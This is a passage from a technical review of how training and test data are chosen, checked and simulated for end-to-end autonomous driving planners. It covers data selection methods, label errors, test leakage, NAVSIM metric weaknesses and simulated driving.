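A clip's usefulness depends on what the planner still lacks, and that changes as the training set grows. MOSAIC, which Dimlioglu and colleagues published in April 2026, forecasts the change and plans around it:

1. **Cluster.** Divide the pool into groups of similar clips. In the main tests the groups were the four cities.
2. **Rank.** Run the current planner on every clip, and order the clips within each cluster by its EPDMS on them.
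3. **Fit.** Add a few hundred clips from one cluster, train briefly and measure the gain in EPDMS. Do this twice per cluster, with n and 2n clips, and fit the curve gain = a(1 − e^(−n/τ)). Here a is the most the cluster could ever add, and τ is the number of clips that delivers 63% of it.
4. **Collect.** Take the next clip from the cluster with the highest marginal gain, which is the fitted gain at n + 1 clips minus the gain at n. Update that cluster's count and repeat until the budget runs out.

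Every curve flattens as clips accumulate, so this one-at-a-time rule finds the best split, provided the gains from different clusters simply add up.

Suppose a team can add 4,000 clips from two clusters. City junctions have a = 4 and τ = 500, and winding suburban roads have a = 8 and τ = 3,000. The first junction clip adds about 4/500 = 0.008 points and the first suburban clip about 8/3,000 = 0.0027, so MOSAIC starts with junctions. The gain from each further junction clip falls to 0.0027 after 500 × ln 3, or about 549, clips. From there, MOSAIC takes roughly one junction clip for every six suburban ones.

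| Junction clips | Suburban clips | Gain from junctions | Gain from suburbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| about 1,040 | about 2,960 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

With a budget of 500, the same team should take no suburban clips, although they would eventually bring twice the gain.

However, small random differences in the pilot results can change the fitted curves a lot. Pilot runs with 200 and 400 suburban clips would gain 0.52 and 1.00 points. If chance reduced the 400-clip gain to 0.90, the fitted ceiling on the gain from suburban clips would be about 2 points instead of 8. Repeated OpenScene runs with 250 added clips varied by much more than that 0.10-point difference, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points. The pilots continue training from one shared starting point, which should remove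 some of that noise but probably not all of it.

MOSAIC still worked well. It matched the score of 4,000 random clips with about 720, or 82% fewer, while coreset selection needed about 1,000. It collected clips in an order similar to that in the invented example. The first 500 or so came from Boston and Singapore, and the next were mostly from Pittsburgh until its clips ran out at around 3,700. MOSAIC left Las Vegas, where the curve was lowest, until late.

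The second test used Navtrain, a subset of OpenScene that the makers of NAVSIM had already filtered to remove trivial driving. Starting from 460 clips, the planner needed 2,400 clips chosen by MOSAIC to match its score from training on the whole pool of 4,141, a 42% reduction. For this result, the team clustered the clips by captions from a vision-language model rather than by city. Choosing 2,400 clips at random scored only about one point lower (89.4 against 90.4), presumably because the filtering had already removed the dullest clips. Uncertainty sampling again did worse than random selection.

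Three details matter to anyone who wants to copy the method:

- It saves training time and no labelling. Calculating EPDMS for every clip takes labelled boxes and maps, and the cheaper signals that the team tried, such as the imitation loss, gave quite different rankings.
- The pilots have to pay for themselves. At the largest budget MOSAIC reached the same score as coreset selection with 16% less computing, pilots included, and the same score as random selection with 57% less. At small budgets it was not the best use of computing time.
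- The paper contradicts itself on the ranking. Its method section takes the clips with the highest EPDMS first, and its ablation, a test with parts of the method removed, takes the lowest. Starting with clips the planner handles badly makes more sense, but a team should try both.

Adding up the gains from each cluster also slightly overestimated the score. On Navtrain, the summed curves predicted 90.6 after 800 clips, but the planner reached 89.1. The planner probably learns some of the same things from clips in different clusters.

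### Matching the roads where the car will drive

Unlike these methods, TTCov, from *Test-Time Coverage* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), chooses training clips based on where the car will drive. It uses a language model to describe each clip as short statements, such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian crosses a crosswalk". It counts how often each statement applies to unlabelled recordings from the target roads, then picks training clips one at a time to match the mix of statements in those recordings as closely as possible.

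On navhard, a set of especially difficult NAVSIM scenes, a planner called LTF scored 20.2 when trained on random clips, 23.6 on coreset clips and 24.4 on clips selected by TTCov, all at a budget equal to the size of Navtrain. Training on the hand-filtered Navtrain itself gave 24.7.

The score rose to 26.2 when the team gave extra weight to rare statements instead of copying the target mix exactly, even though this moved the training set further from the mix in the test scenes. This result supports oversampling rare situations even when they stay rare on the road.

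Chang and colleagues acknowledge that TTCov cannot search for a hazard that is missing from both the test recordings and the language model's knowledge. TTCov also selected its training clips using the same scenes that later tested the planner, though not their labels. A company could do the same with recordings from a city it plans to enter, but the scores measure how well the planner does on a known target and may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

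### Estimating what one drive is worth

A cluster can hide large differences between its drives. *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) assigns each drive its own value. This value estimates the effect of training a particular planner on slightly more of that drive. Chengkai Xu of Tongji University led both this study and the survey with the value formula.

The estimate comes from influence functions, a technique for predicting the effect of a training example without retraining. Let q_i be the gradient for drive i, which describes how the drive's loss changes as each weight changes, and let H be the curvature of the loss on the real training data. Adding the drive with a tiny weight η moves the best setting of the planner's weights β a little. At the new optimum the gradients must still sum to zero, and differentiating that condition at η = 0 gives:

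dβ/dη = −H⁻¹ q_i

Now take scene j from a calibration set, 4,000 real scenes that the team held out of the training data. With q_j as its gradient, the fall in the planner's loss on scene j is:

g_ij = q_jᵀ H⁻¹ q_i

PAD then weights each calibration scene by how well the planner already drives it. If the planner's EPDMS on scene j is s_j, the weight is A_j = (s_j − mean) / standard deviation, and the value of the drive is:

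ψ_i = Σ_j A_j g_ij

For a real planner, H is far too large to invert. PAD uses only the weights in the part of the planner that produces the path, and compresses each gradient to 2,048 numbers with a random projection. It replaces H with a matrix built from the compressed gradients of a few thousand real drives. After solving one system of equations, PAD needs only one dot product for each candidate.

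A_j is negative for scenes the planner handles badly, so PAD penalises drives that reduce the loss on them. For example, if the planner scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 on three calibration scenes, the last of them a pedestrian at night, the weights are 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40. A drive that reduces the loss by 0.1 on each of the two good scenes gets a value of +0.14. A drive that reduces it by 0.1 on the pedestrian scene gets −0.14, so PAD ranks it near the bottom, although it would bring the planner closer to what the human did there. The team wants to favour updates that resemble good driving and avoid those that resemble bad driving. Only experiments can show whether this works.

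### The removal test and the quarter that beat the whole

To check the values, Xu and colleagues sorted SimScale, a pool of 208,413 synthetic drives, by ψ for a planner called DiffusionDrive. They split the pool into fifths, removed one fifth at a time and retrained. With the full pool, the planner scored 84.3 after this short training run.

| Fifth removed | Change in EPDMS | 95% interval | Change in no at-fault collision | Change in extended comfort |
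|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 | +0.15 | +4.84 |
| Second | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 | +0.78 | +4.47 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| Fourth | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 | +0.42 | −5.72 |
| Highest values | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.95 |

Removing the drives that PAD rated harmful helped, and removing those it rated most useful hurt. The rank correlation between a group's value and the effect of removing it is −0.90, but with only five groups this is modest evidence (an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.083). Contrary to PAD's ranking, the second fifth did more harm than the lowest.

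Removing PAD's most valuable fifth of drives mainly reduced comfort, meaning that successive plans agreed less with one another. At-fault collisions barely changed, so in this test those drives mainly helped the planner learn to drive smoothly.

For the main comparison the team trained DiffusionDrive for longer, on all the real drives plus different parts of the synthetic pool:

| Synthetic drives added | EPDMS on navtest | EPDMS on navhard |
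|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 27.9 |
| The whole pool | 85.5 | 31.3 |
| Only those by PDM, one of the pool's simulated experts | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| A random 25% | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| PAD's 25% | 88.3 | 32.9 |

Training on a quarter of the pool, about 52,000 drives, therefore gave better scores on both test sets than training on all of it. The paper gives two navtest scores for the full pool. Its main table lists 85.5 for the full pool and 85.9 for the PDM drives alone, but a later table and the text give 85.9 for the full pool. The 85.5 is the safer figure because only the main table lists the full pool and the PDM drives separately. Using that figure, PAD leads the full pool by 2.8 points and the PDM drives alone by 2.4.

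The same mix-up may affect the study's two other planners, LTF and MeanFuser. When trained on the quarter of the pool that PAD selected, they beat their "full pool" scores by 1.2 and 1.9 points, but the progress figures printed beside the "full pool" scores look like the ones for PDM drives alone.

Better progress accounts for most of PAD's gain over real data. The ego-progress measure rose from 87.6 to 96.6, which contributes roughly 2.6 of the 3.5 points under the EPDMS formula. The no-collision measure went from 98.2 to 98.3. Training on a random quarter of the pool brought the same progress, but unlike PAD, it made the driving much less comfortable and kept the car on the drivable surface slightly less often.

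### One planner's good data is another's noise

The team also valued the same 208,413 drives separately for three planners, DiffusionDrive, LTF and MeanFuser, which produce their paths in different ways. The rank correlations between the three sets of values were only 0.03 to 0.11. For any two planners, about 15% of the drives that were in at least one top quarter were in both. Two quarters drawn at random would have an overlap of 14% by the same measure.

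If the best drives to train on depend on the planner, it is hard to call any dataset good in general. A company that replaced its planner would have to choose its data again, and a public "curated" set would have been chosen to suit someone else's model. The best amount of data also varied, with DiffusionDrive doing best on 25% of the pool and the other two planners on 75%.

Noise could also explain why the planners' lists differ. PAD draws one random sample per drive for two of the planners and compresses millions of numbers into 2,048, so two estimates for the same planner might disagree. The study does not report how closely such estimates agree, and it does not train one planner on the list made for another, which would directly show how much the wrong list hurts performance. PAD did help all three planners, so the lists can't be pure noise.

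Selection also reduced the number of scenes that got worse. Compared with the same planner trained on real drives only, DiffusionDrive scored lower on 11.6% of navtest scenes after training with the quarter that PAD selected, and on 32.2% after what the paper calls full-pool training. For LTF the shares were 11.8% and 44.9%, and for MeanFuser 13.4% and 51.0%. The average score rose in every case, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed that half of MeanFuser's scenes got worse after full-pool training.

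Xu and colleagues call a regression catastrophic when a scene loses more than 50 points compared with the planner trained on the full pool. In their removal test, removing the most valuable fifth produced 411 catastrophic regressions, and removing either of the two least valuable fifths produced between 310 and 418. The total number of degraded scenes was higher when the most valuable fifth was removed, at 3,611 against 2,508 to 2,721. The values therefore predicted how many scenes would get somewhat worse, but were little help in predicting the number of catastrophic regressions, which a safety engineer would want to know first.

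### Rare hazards and the average score

MOSAIC, TTCov and PAD have all shown their gains on NAVSIM, whose real recordings come from the same four cities, and two of the three come from overlapping teams at NVIDIA. The pools are also small, with 120 hours in OpenScene compared with 447,000 in Waymo's scaling study. MOSAIC's lead over random selection on OpenScene shrank from 5.8 points with 1,000 selected clips to 2.7 with 8,000. The lead may shrink further at company scale, or a far larger pool may contain more useful clips, but nobody has published a comparison at that scale.

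The more basic problem is that all three methods optimize for, or report, a mean EPDMS. Suppose a test set of 10,000 scenes has five in which a child steps out from behind a parked van, and the planner scores 0 on each. Training clips that raised all five scores to 100 would raise the mean by only 0.05 points. Results vary between pilot runs by far more than that, so MOSAIC would probably detect no gain, assign the cluster a ceiling near zero and collect from it last. PAD would treat the five scenes as examples of bad driving and could rate the clips that help with them lower.

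A team could work around this by making collisions count for more, since MOSAIC accepts any formula that combines the nine measures. Five scenes would still give a noisy signal, though. The team could also give rare statements extra weight, as TTCov does. The most direct option is to set the rare clips aside before running any optimiser, which also fits the practice of writing down minimum numbers for each hazard.

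Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, did something like this for a closed-loop driving contest. From 9,924 candidate clips they chose 1,400 in three ways:

- They sorted clips into 240 types by how the car accelerated, how it turned and what was around it, and filled the types that their existing data covered thinly.
- They had a vision-language model tag the clips, because a construction detour and a school bus unloading can fall into the same type.
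- They looked for clips that were unlike the existing training data and close to scenes where the planner had failed.

Lim and colleagues kept every clip tagged as an accident or a breakdown and nearly every one with an emergency vehicle, and sampled the common kinds sparsely. They did not train a second planner on 1,400 random clips for comparison, so the effect of the selection is unknown. The selection also depends on accurate tags. A model tagged each clip from a single forward camera, so it could miss an ambulance coming up from behind, and that clip would then be sampled like an ordinary one.

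## Checking labels and separating test data

A search for ambulance clips returns only those in which the ambulance is labelled. Test scores also depend on labels. NAVSIM represents other road users as labelled boxes, so a planned path through a parked van with no box counts as collision-free. Even when every label is correct, a test can mislead if the planner has already trained on the test streets or can score well without using sensor data about the road.

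### Labelling by hand, by model or by both

Many developers send short recordings to a labelling company, whose staff draw a 3D box around each road user in every frame. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes one developer whose own experts then audit the labels, though auditing all of them would cost too much. People mostly miss objects that are hard to label because they are small, half hidden or packed closely together.

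An offline model is a network that labels recordings in a data centre, where it can be larger and slower than anything in the car. It can also use later frames, so if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, it can mark where they were standing before. Abbaspour and colleagues list 3D boxes, lanes, traffic lights, signs and free space among the labels such models produce. The models' errors tend to repeat. A model that labels a cyclist with a trailer as a small car will probably do so in every clip, leaving no correct labels in the training set to counter the error.

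In a mixed process, a model or a first labeller suggests a label and other people correct it. This saves time, but people tend to accept what they are shown. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this by having some annotators classify objects with a suggested class on screen and others without one. On street scenes from Cityscapes, the suggestion raised the probability that annotators chose the suggested class by 6.1 percentage points. It had no such effect on KITTI, but raised the probability by 16.8 points on photographs of kitchen objects. The suggestions came from earlier annotators, but a model's suggestions would probably influence people similarly where objects are ambiguous.

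### Error rates in public datasets

Kang and colleagues searched the validation scenes of a dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft and labelled by a leading vendor. Penquitt and colleagues had experts look for unlabelled objects in KITTI and Cityscapes. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) measured whether boxes around moving vehicles were in the right place.

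| Dataset | What the team checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft Level 5 | 46 scenes (Kang and colleagues) | Errors in 32 scenes |
| KITTI | 600 images (Penquitt and colleagues) | No label on 41.5% of visible objects |
| Cityscapes | 500 images (Penquitt and colleagues) | No label on 11.1% of visible objects |
| Argoverse 2 | The 10 drives with the fastest traffic (Justo Miro and colleagues) | Position errors along the road with a standard deviation of about 0.45 m |
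| MAN TruckScenes | 10 drives (Justo Miro and colleagues) | The same, about 0.85 m |

The KITTI figure counts every visible object, including those in areas that KITTI's makers deliberately marked "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues also made a stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall on whose class annotators largely agreed. By that count, missing objects amount to 2.4% of KITTI's original labels, badly placed boxes to 5.5% and wrong classes to 1.2%.

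The position errors arise because a spinning lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 metres a second moves 3 metres in that time. Each box is supposed to show where the car was at one reference moment. If the lidar hit the car 30 milliseconds later and the labeller fitted the box to those points, the box is 0.9 metres too far ahead. Justo Miro and colleagues corrected the boxes by shifting each lidar point to the reference moment and looking for a physically plausible path that also fitted the shifted points. Some boxes had been off by up to 2.5 metres. The errors grew with speed and were as large for nearby vehicles as for distant ones.

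### What the errors did to models and scores

Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels had average precision between 65 and 79 when Penquitt and colleagues tested them against those labels, but only about 27 against the corrected labels. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, overtaking them. The three detectors had probably learned to ignore whatever KITTI's labellers ignored. Some of those omissions are a convention rather than a fault, since a detector may not need to report a car 150 metres away. On the other three datasets, the ranking of detectors changed little.

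Small position errors can also change a ranking. Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors of the size they had measured to Argoverse 2's validation labels. The average precision of VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger drop than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. The error sizes came from drives with unusually fast traffic, so the effect on the whole dataset is probably smaller. The experiment changed only the labels used for testing, and the team left for later work how much a detector would gain from training on corrected boxes.

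### Automatic checks and their blind spot

Since experts cannot check every label, developers use software to decide which ones they should look at. Kang and colleagues built a checker called Fixy, which works like this:

1. Run a detector over the scene and link its boxes from frame to frame, so that each object becomes a track.
2. Discard every track that overlaps a human label.
3. Score the remaining tracks by how ordinary their size and speed are, judging by existing labels. A truck-sized box that moves like a truck for several seconds is probably a truck that the labellers missed.
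4. Show the highest-scoring tracks to an auditor.

On the Lyft data, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for the best version of an earlier set of hand-written rules. The team also searched one 15-second scene of its own data exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects, 18 of which Fixy had listed. One object Fixy found was a motorcycle close to the car, visible between other vehicles for less than a second, which both the vendor and the company's own auditors had missed.

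But Fixy can only list objects that its detector has found, and it drops any track with two observations or fewer. If the detector learned from labels that leave out half-hidden motorcycles, it may miss them too, in which case Fixy will pass the labels that omit them. Kang and colleagues saw a milder form of this when the detector trained on Lyft's noisy public labels gave worse predictions than the one trained on labels that experts had already audited.

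A common way to estimate how many objects everyone has missed is to compare two independent searches, but this also fails when both searches miss the same objects. Suppose a street has 110 pedestrians, ten of them almost hidden behind parked cars. The labeller finds 90 of the 100 visible pedestrians, the checker finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. The lists contain 98 different people, so the estimate implies that two are missing. The actual number is twelve, including the ten almost hidden pedestrians, who are the most likely to step out in front of the car.

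Penquitt and colleagues tested automatic checks on the real label errors they had found, whereas earlier studies had mostly used artificial ones. A simple baseline, which sorts the detector's unmatched boxes by confidence, beat three purpose-built methods on all four datasets. At its best setting, it found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% of those in Cityscapes, where nearly three-quarters of its suggestions were false alarms. Reviewing every unmatched box in KITTI would have caught almost all the errors, but only about one box in 56 pointed to a real error. The detector had therefore usually marked something near the missing object, but with too little confidence for the box to stand out. The tests used a generous rule for what counts as a match.

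A better check has different weaknesses from the labeller. Lidar can show a pedestrian whom the camera missed in the dark, and later frames can show what was behind the van. The most reliable check, and the most expensive, is to have people relabel a sample without seeing any suggested labels.

### Test drives through familiar streets

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for independence between training and test data. Most datasets are split by whole drives to achieve this, but a training drive and a test drive can still cover the same street.

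*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured how overlap between training and test locations affects online mapping, in which a network draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors alone. nuScenes covers only about five square kilometres, and 85.5% of its test samples lie within five metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% for Argoverse 2. The researchers drew new splits in which training and test streets do not overlap, keeping the mix of districts similar. They also made a harder set that holds out whole cities or, in Singapore, whole districts. The table gives the mean average precision of MapTRv2, one of the best mapping networks at the time, retrained for each split.

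| Split | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Separate streets | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Separate cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

The networks' output suggests how they got their higher scores. One network trained on the original nuScenes split drew a side road that was not visible in any of the car's images and a lane line hidden behind trucks, apparently because it had recognised the place and recalled its map. After training on the separated split, a network of the same design drew neither.

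Leakage also made extra data look more useful than it was. The researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 when the training and test streets were separate. A team that set its data budget from pilots on the original split could have paid for those extra frames and gained almost nothing in a new neighbourhood. Training the network to estimate depth as an additional task had helped on the original split but gave no significant improvement on the new one. The networks ranked in much the same order on both splits, so the original scores were more reliable for choosing a network than for predicting how well it would work.

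Whether a test on streets from the training data is valid depends on the intended use. For a robotaxi that stays in one mapped district, such a test is fair as long as the traffic is new. A car sold across a continent needs to be tested on streets that are not in the training data. The study covers mapping, not planning, but a planner could also rely on memory by recognising a junction and recalling the path that drivers took through it.

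Leakage can also enter when a team chooses between versions of its model. *Driving on Registers*, which introduced the planner DrivoR, used a NAVSIM v2 validation set that overlaps the test set. The paper discloses the overlap, and the benchmark's makers approved the use of this set. Choosing a model using test scenes is a milder form of leakage than training on them, but it still favours versions that happen to suit those scenes.

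### Planning without looking at the road

A planner can also pass a test without having seen the test streets if the car's motion is easy to predict, as it is in most recorded driving. Suppose a car is travelling straight ahead at 10 metres a second, and the planner predicts that it will continue at that speed. After three seconds, the prediction is almost exactly right if the driver does nothing, and only 4.5 metres off if the driver brakes gently, at one metre per second squared.

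*Is Ego Status All You Need?* showed that a small network could match the best planners in the open-loop test on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or anyone on it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The other planners may still have used their cameras, but the test could not establish whether they did.

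Dauner and colleagues reached a related conclusion with nuPlan in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-Based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Their rule-based planner follows the centre of the lane, tries a few speeds and sideways offsets in a quick simulation, and drives the best combination. It beat the learned planners in closed-loop tests. In that year's nuPlan competition, the entry that ranked first in the open-loop test did poorly in closed loop. nuPlan does not test perception, so the rule-based planner did not have to handle perception errors.

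### What NAVSIM changed

NAVSIM, introduced in 2024, was partly a response to these results. It scores safety and progress, so resembling the human driver no longer earns points by itself. The first version's score, PDMS, is a shorter form of the EPDMS. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network given only the car's own motion scored 66.4 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser and 94.8 for DrivoR. A planner with no information about its surroundings therefore no longer gets the top score, but it can still earn about two-thirds of the points.

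Learned planners have also overtaken the rule-based planner from 2023 on the first version of NAVSIM. *Driving on Registers* reports that the rule-based planner scores 89.1 when given the true positions of everything around it. DrivoR scores higher using only cameras. However, other road users in NAVSIM replay their recorded paths and do not react, and DrivoR was trained on the same weighted measures that make up the score.

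Wang and colleagues compared the score with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other traffic does react. Across eight planners, the rank correlation was 0.90. The average distance from the human path, compared across seven planners, did not correlate significantly with the Bench2Drive results. Eight planners is a small sample, and the team took the scores from published papers instead of rerunning the planners.

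The exceptions are also hard to explain. SafeDrive came third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, because Bench2Drive penalises slowness. But VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM and still overtook it on Bench2Drive, so caution cannot fully explain the drop. Bench2Drive scores also depend on the rule for slow driving. Hydra-NeXt's driving score is 73.9 under one version of the rule and 65.9 under another.

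### Training on the score

Many planners now have a second training stage that uses the NAVSIM score, or something close to it, as the reward. Guan and colleagues warn that this can fit a planner to the score's thresholds. Zhu and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing several planners before and after this stage.

The first version of the score does not account for driving on the wrong side of the road, among other things. A test compared 42 pairs of plans that differed only in direction. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic and scored practically the same as the others. After reward training, the score of the planner ReCogDrive rose from 86.3 to 90.5, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 98.0% to 96.7% and its lane keeping worsened.

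NAVSIM v2 added direction and lane keeping to its score, which exposes some of the distortion that training on a score can cause. In its full two-round test on difficult scenes, the gains of ReCogDrive and another planner, Qwen-Drive, were no longer distinguishable from noise. A third planner, NoRD, improved on nearly every measure under both versions, so training on a score does not always distort the driving.

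Another weakness of NAVSIM is that a planner can produce jagged plans with little effect on its score. NAVSIM uses a simulated controller to steer a simple model of a car towards the plan, then scores the resulting motion, which is smoother than the plan. When Zhu and colleagues removed more than 70% of the wobble from the plans of one reward-trained planner, its average score changed by less than one point.

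To test whether this matters, they ran the planners in closed loop on 288 scenes chosen because another planner had failed there. In one version the controller smoothed each plan, and in the other, called playback, the car followed the plan exactly.

| Planner | With controller, before → after reward training | With playback, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (small version) | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
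| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

Reward training greatly improved the first two planners in one simulator and made them much worse in the other. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road 66 times before the training and 27 times after it. In playback, the count rose from 26 to 111. In an earlier playback run, most of its plans included slowing down a moment later, but each new plan tended to delay the slowing and set a higher speed. Real cars have controllers and cannot follow an arbitrary path, so playback is not the more realistic test. But the results differ so much that a gain on NAVSIM may depend on how closely a car's real controller resembles the simulated one.

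### A checklist for test data

1. **Split by place, then by drive.** Assign each street to training, validation or test before assigning any recordings, and report the share of test frames within five metres of a training frame. Hold out a whole city if the car will be sold in cities it has not seen.
2. **Keep one test set hidden.** A separate group should hold the scenes and labels, run the tests and limit how often developers can ask for a score. Choosing the best of 50 versions on the same scenes is a slow way of training on them.
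3. **Run trivial baselines.** Test a planner that receives only the car's own speed, and a simple rule-based one. If the new planner barely beats the first, the test says little about whether it can see.
4. **Test on something the planner did not train for.** Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test on real recordings and one in which traffic reacts. Report each measure separately, with the controller and the version of the scoring code.
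5. **Audit the labels of rare classes from scratch.** If auditors working without suggestions find 300 motorcycles and the dataset has labels for all of them, the share of missing motorcycles is probably below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Choose the frames by place and time of day. A search of the labels for motorcycles would return only the ones that somebody had already found.

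## Adding simulated and generated driving

Auditing labels corrects the data that cars have recorded, but those recordings contain few crashes, near misses or recoveries because the drivers are careful. The events in one of Waymo's long-tail test sets make up less than 0.003% of daily driving, according to *RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

An ordinary recording also contains only the path the driver took, and none of the paths beside it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched a library of 16,000 paths for ones that were on average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's but scored zero on the EPDMS. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of their training examples. A planner that only imitates the driver never learns which of these nearby paths fail.

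### Three choices in closed-loop training

In closed-loop training, a planner learns from the consequences of actions that the recorded driver did not take. Chitta, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, sort the methods by three choices:

- **Where the actions come from.** Either the planner itself drives, or engineers alter recorded drives.
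- **What produces the response.** A real car on a real road can do so, and so can a simulator or a world model, a network that has learned to predict how a scene develops.
- **What the training optimises.** The planner can imitate an expert in the new situations, collect rewards by reinforcement learning, or combine the two.

In DAgger, the planner drives and then learns to imitate an expert. NVIDIA's 2016 work also used imitation, but it altered recorded driving by shifting the camera images. Engineers can prepare altered recordings once and reuse them for any planner, but the recordings contain only the errors engineers anticipated. A planner that drives during training makes its own errors, but the simulator has to run throughout. For an end-to-end system, the simulator must also render camera images at every step. Chitta and colleagues identify the computation this requires, along with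 the gap between rendered and real images, as the main new difficulty.

### Redrawing recorded scenes

RAP gives up realism so that rendering takes little compute. From the labels of a recorded scene, it draws vehicles and pedestrians as coloured boxes and the road as flat shapes and lines on a black background. Feng and colleagues argue that driving depends on geometry and movement, not on texture or lighting. They shift the car's recorded path sideways and lengthwise, so that the planner gets views from places the driver never went. They also draw the scene from the position of another vehicle, which turns one recording into several.

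A planner trained on drawings still has to work with camera images. Feng and colleagues pair each real image with a drawing of the same moment and train the planner's network to produce similar internal features for both. They also train a second network to distinguish real images from drawings by those features, and train the planner's network to make that distinction harder.

To test the shifted paths, the team trained a planner on 85,000 real examples, then added 8,500 shifted ones. The score on NAVSIM v2, whose second round starts from positions off the human's path, rose from 32.5 to 36.9. The score on the first version of NAVSIM stayed at 92.5, so a team using only that test would have had no reason to keep the shifted examples.

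EPDMS totals are again hard to compare between papers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* lists the same results for RAP on all nine measures but a total of 39.6. The two totals differ by more than half the gain.

Adding examples from the other vehicles' viewpoints also reduced the planner's error, but slowly. Feng and colleagues fitted its open-loop error as 1.2173 − 0.021 ln x, where x is the number of added examples. Going from 1,000 to a million examples therefore cuts the error from about 1.07 to 0.93 metres. These examples take almost no effort to produce, since the method needs labels but no camera images. Only about 120 of the 1,200 hours of driving they used had camera recordings.

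### Rebuilding real scenes

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, chose realistic images instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Rebuild a recorded scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to the camera images. Each vehicle is a separate cloud that engineers can move.
2. Replace four seconds of the human's driving with another path. It can end up to 20 metres further along or back, up to two metres to the side, and up to 20 degrees off course. The surrounding vehicles adjust their speed to the car by a simple car-following formula.
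3. Find a good way to continue from there. A "recovery" expert picks a human path that leads back to where the driver actually went. A "planner" expert, the rule-based planner from 2023 with access to everyone's true position, drives on from the new place. The team keeps a continuation only if it earns full marks on every EPDMS measure except progress, where half is enough.
4. Render the camera images and mix the new scenes with the real ones.

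The team produced 147,000 recovery scenes and 237,000 planner scenes from about 100,000 real scenes. The table gives the EPDMS of four planners when trained on real data alone and when trained with the best kind of simulated data added.

| Planner | navhard, real only | navhard, with simulation | navtest, real only | navtest, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
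| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger image network | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The largest gain, 8.6 points, may be a little smaller, because another table in the paper gives 45.9 instead of 46.9 for what appears to be the same run.

Simulated data improved every planner, but how much each could use depended on its design. LTF, which outputs a single path, began to get worse once the training set held about as many simulated scenes as real ones. DiffusionDrive, a network of similar size that can represent several good paths, kept improving steadily. Simulation supplies many different continuations of the same scene, which worsens the averaging problem of single-path planners. Training on a quarter of the SimScale pool, chosen by PAD, worked better than training on all of it.

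The planner expert usually beat the recovery expert, which always steers back to the same recorded drive and so adds less variety as the pool grows. But training on the planner expert also made DiffusionDrive's successive plans less consistent, and its score for agreement between them fell from 72.8 to 31.9 in the second round of navhard. Tian and colleagues attribute some loss of comfort to this rule-based expert.

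Both versions of GTRS-Dense scored higher with reactive traffic than with a larger set of scenes without it. They scored 44.4 and 46.7 with 120,000 scenes in which other vehicles responded to the car, and 43.7 and 45.6 with 141,000 scenes in which they did not.

### World models

A world model predicts what will follow a given action, either as video or as a compressed internal description. It can serve as a simulator that nobody had to build by hand. The planner outputs an action, the world model generates what the cameras would show next, and the planner responds. A world model can also generate places that no camera filmed, as in the tunnel example from Li and colleagues' survey.

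A world model learns from recordings, however, and recordings contain few bad actions and even fewer of their results. If the car steers toward a barrier, the model may generate open road in its place, because the road nearly always continues ahead of the car in the training data. A planner trained in this model would learn that steering toward barriers is harmless.

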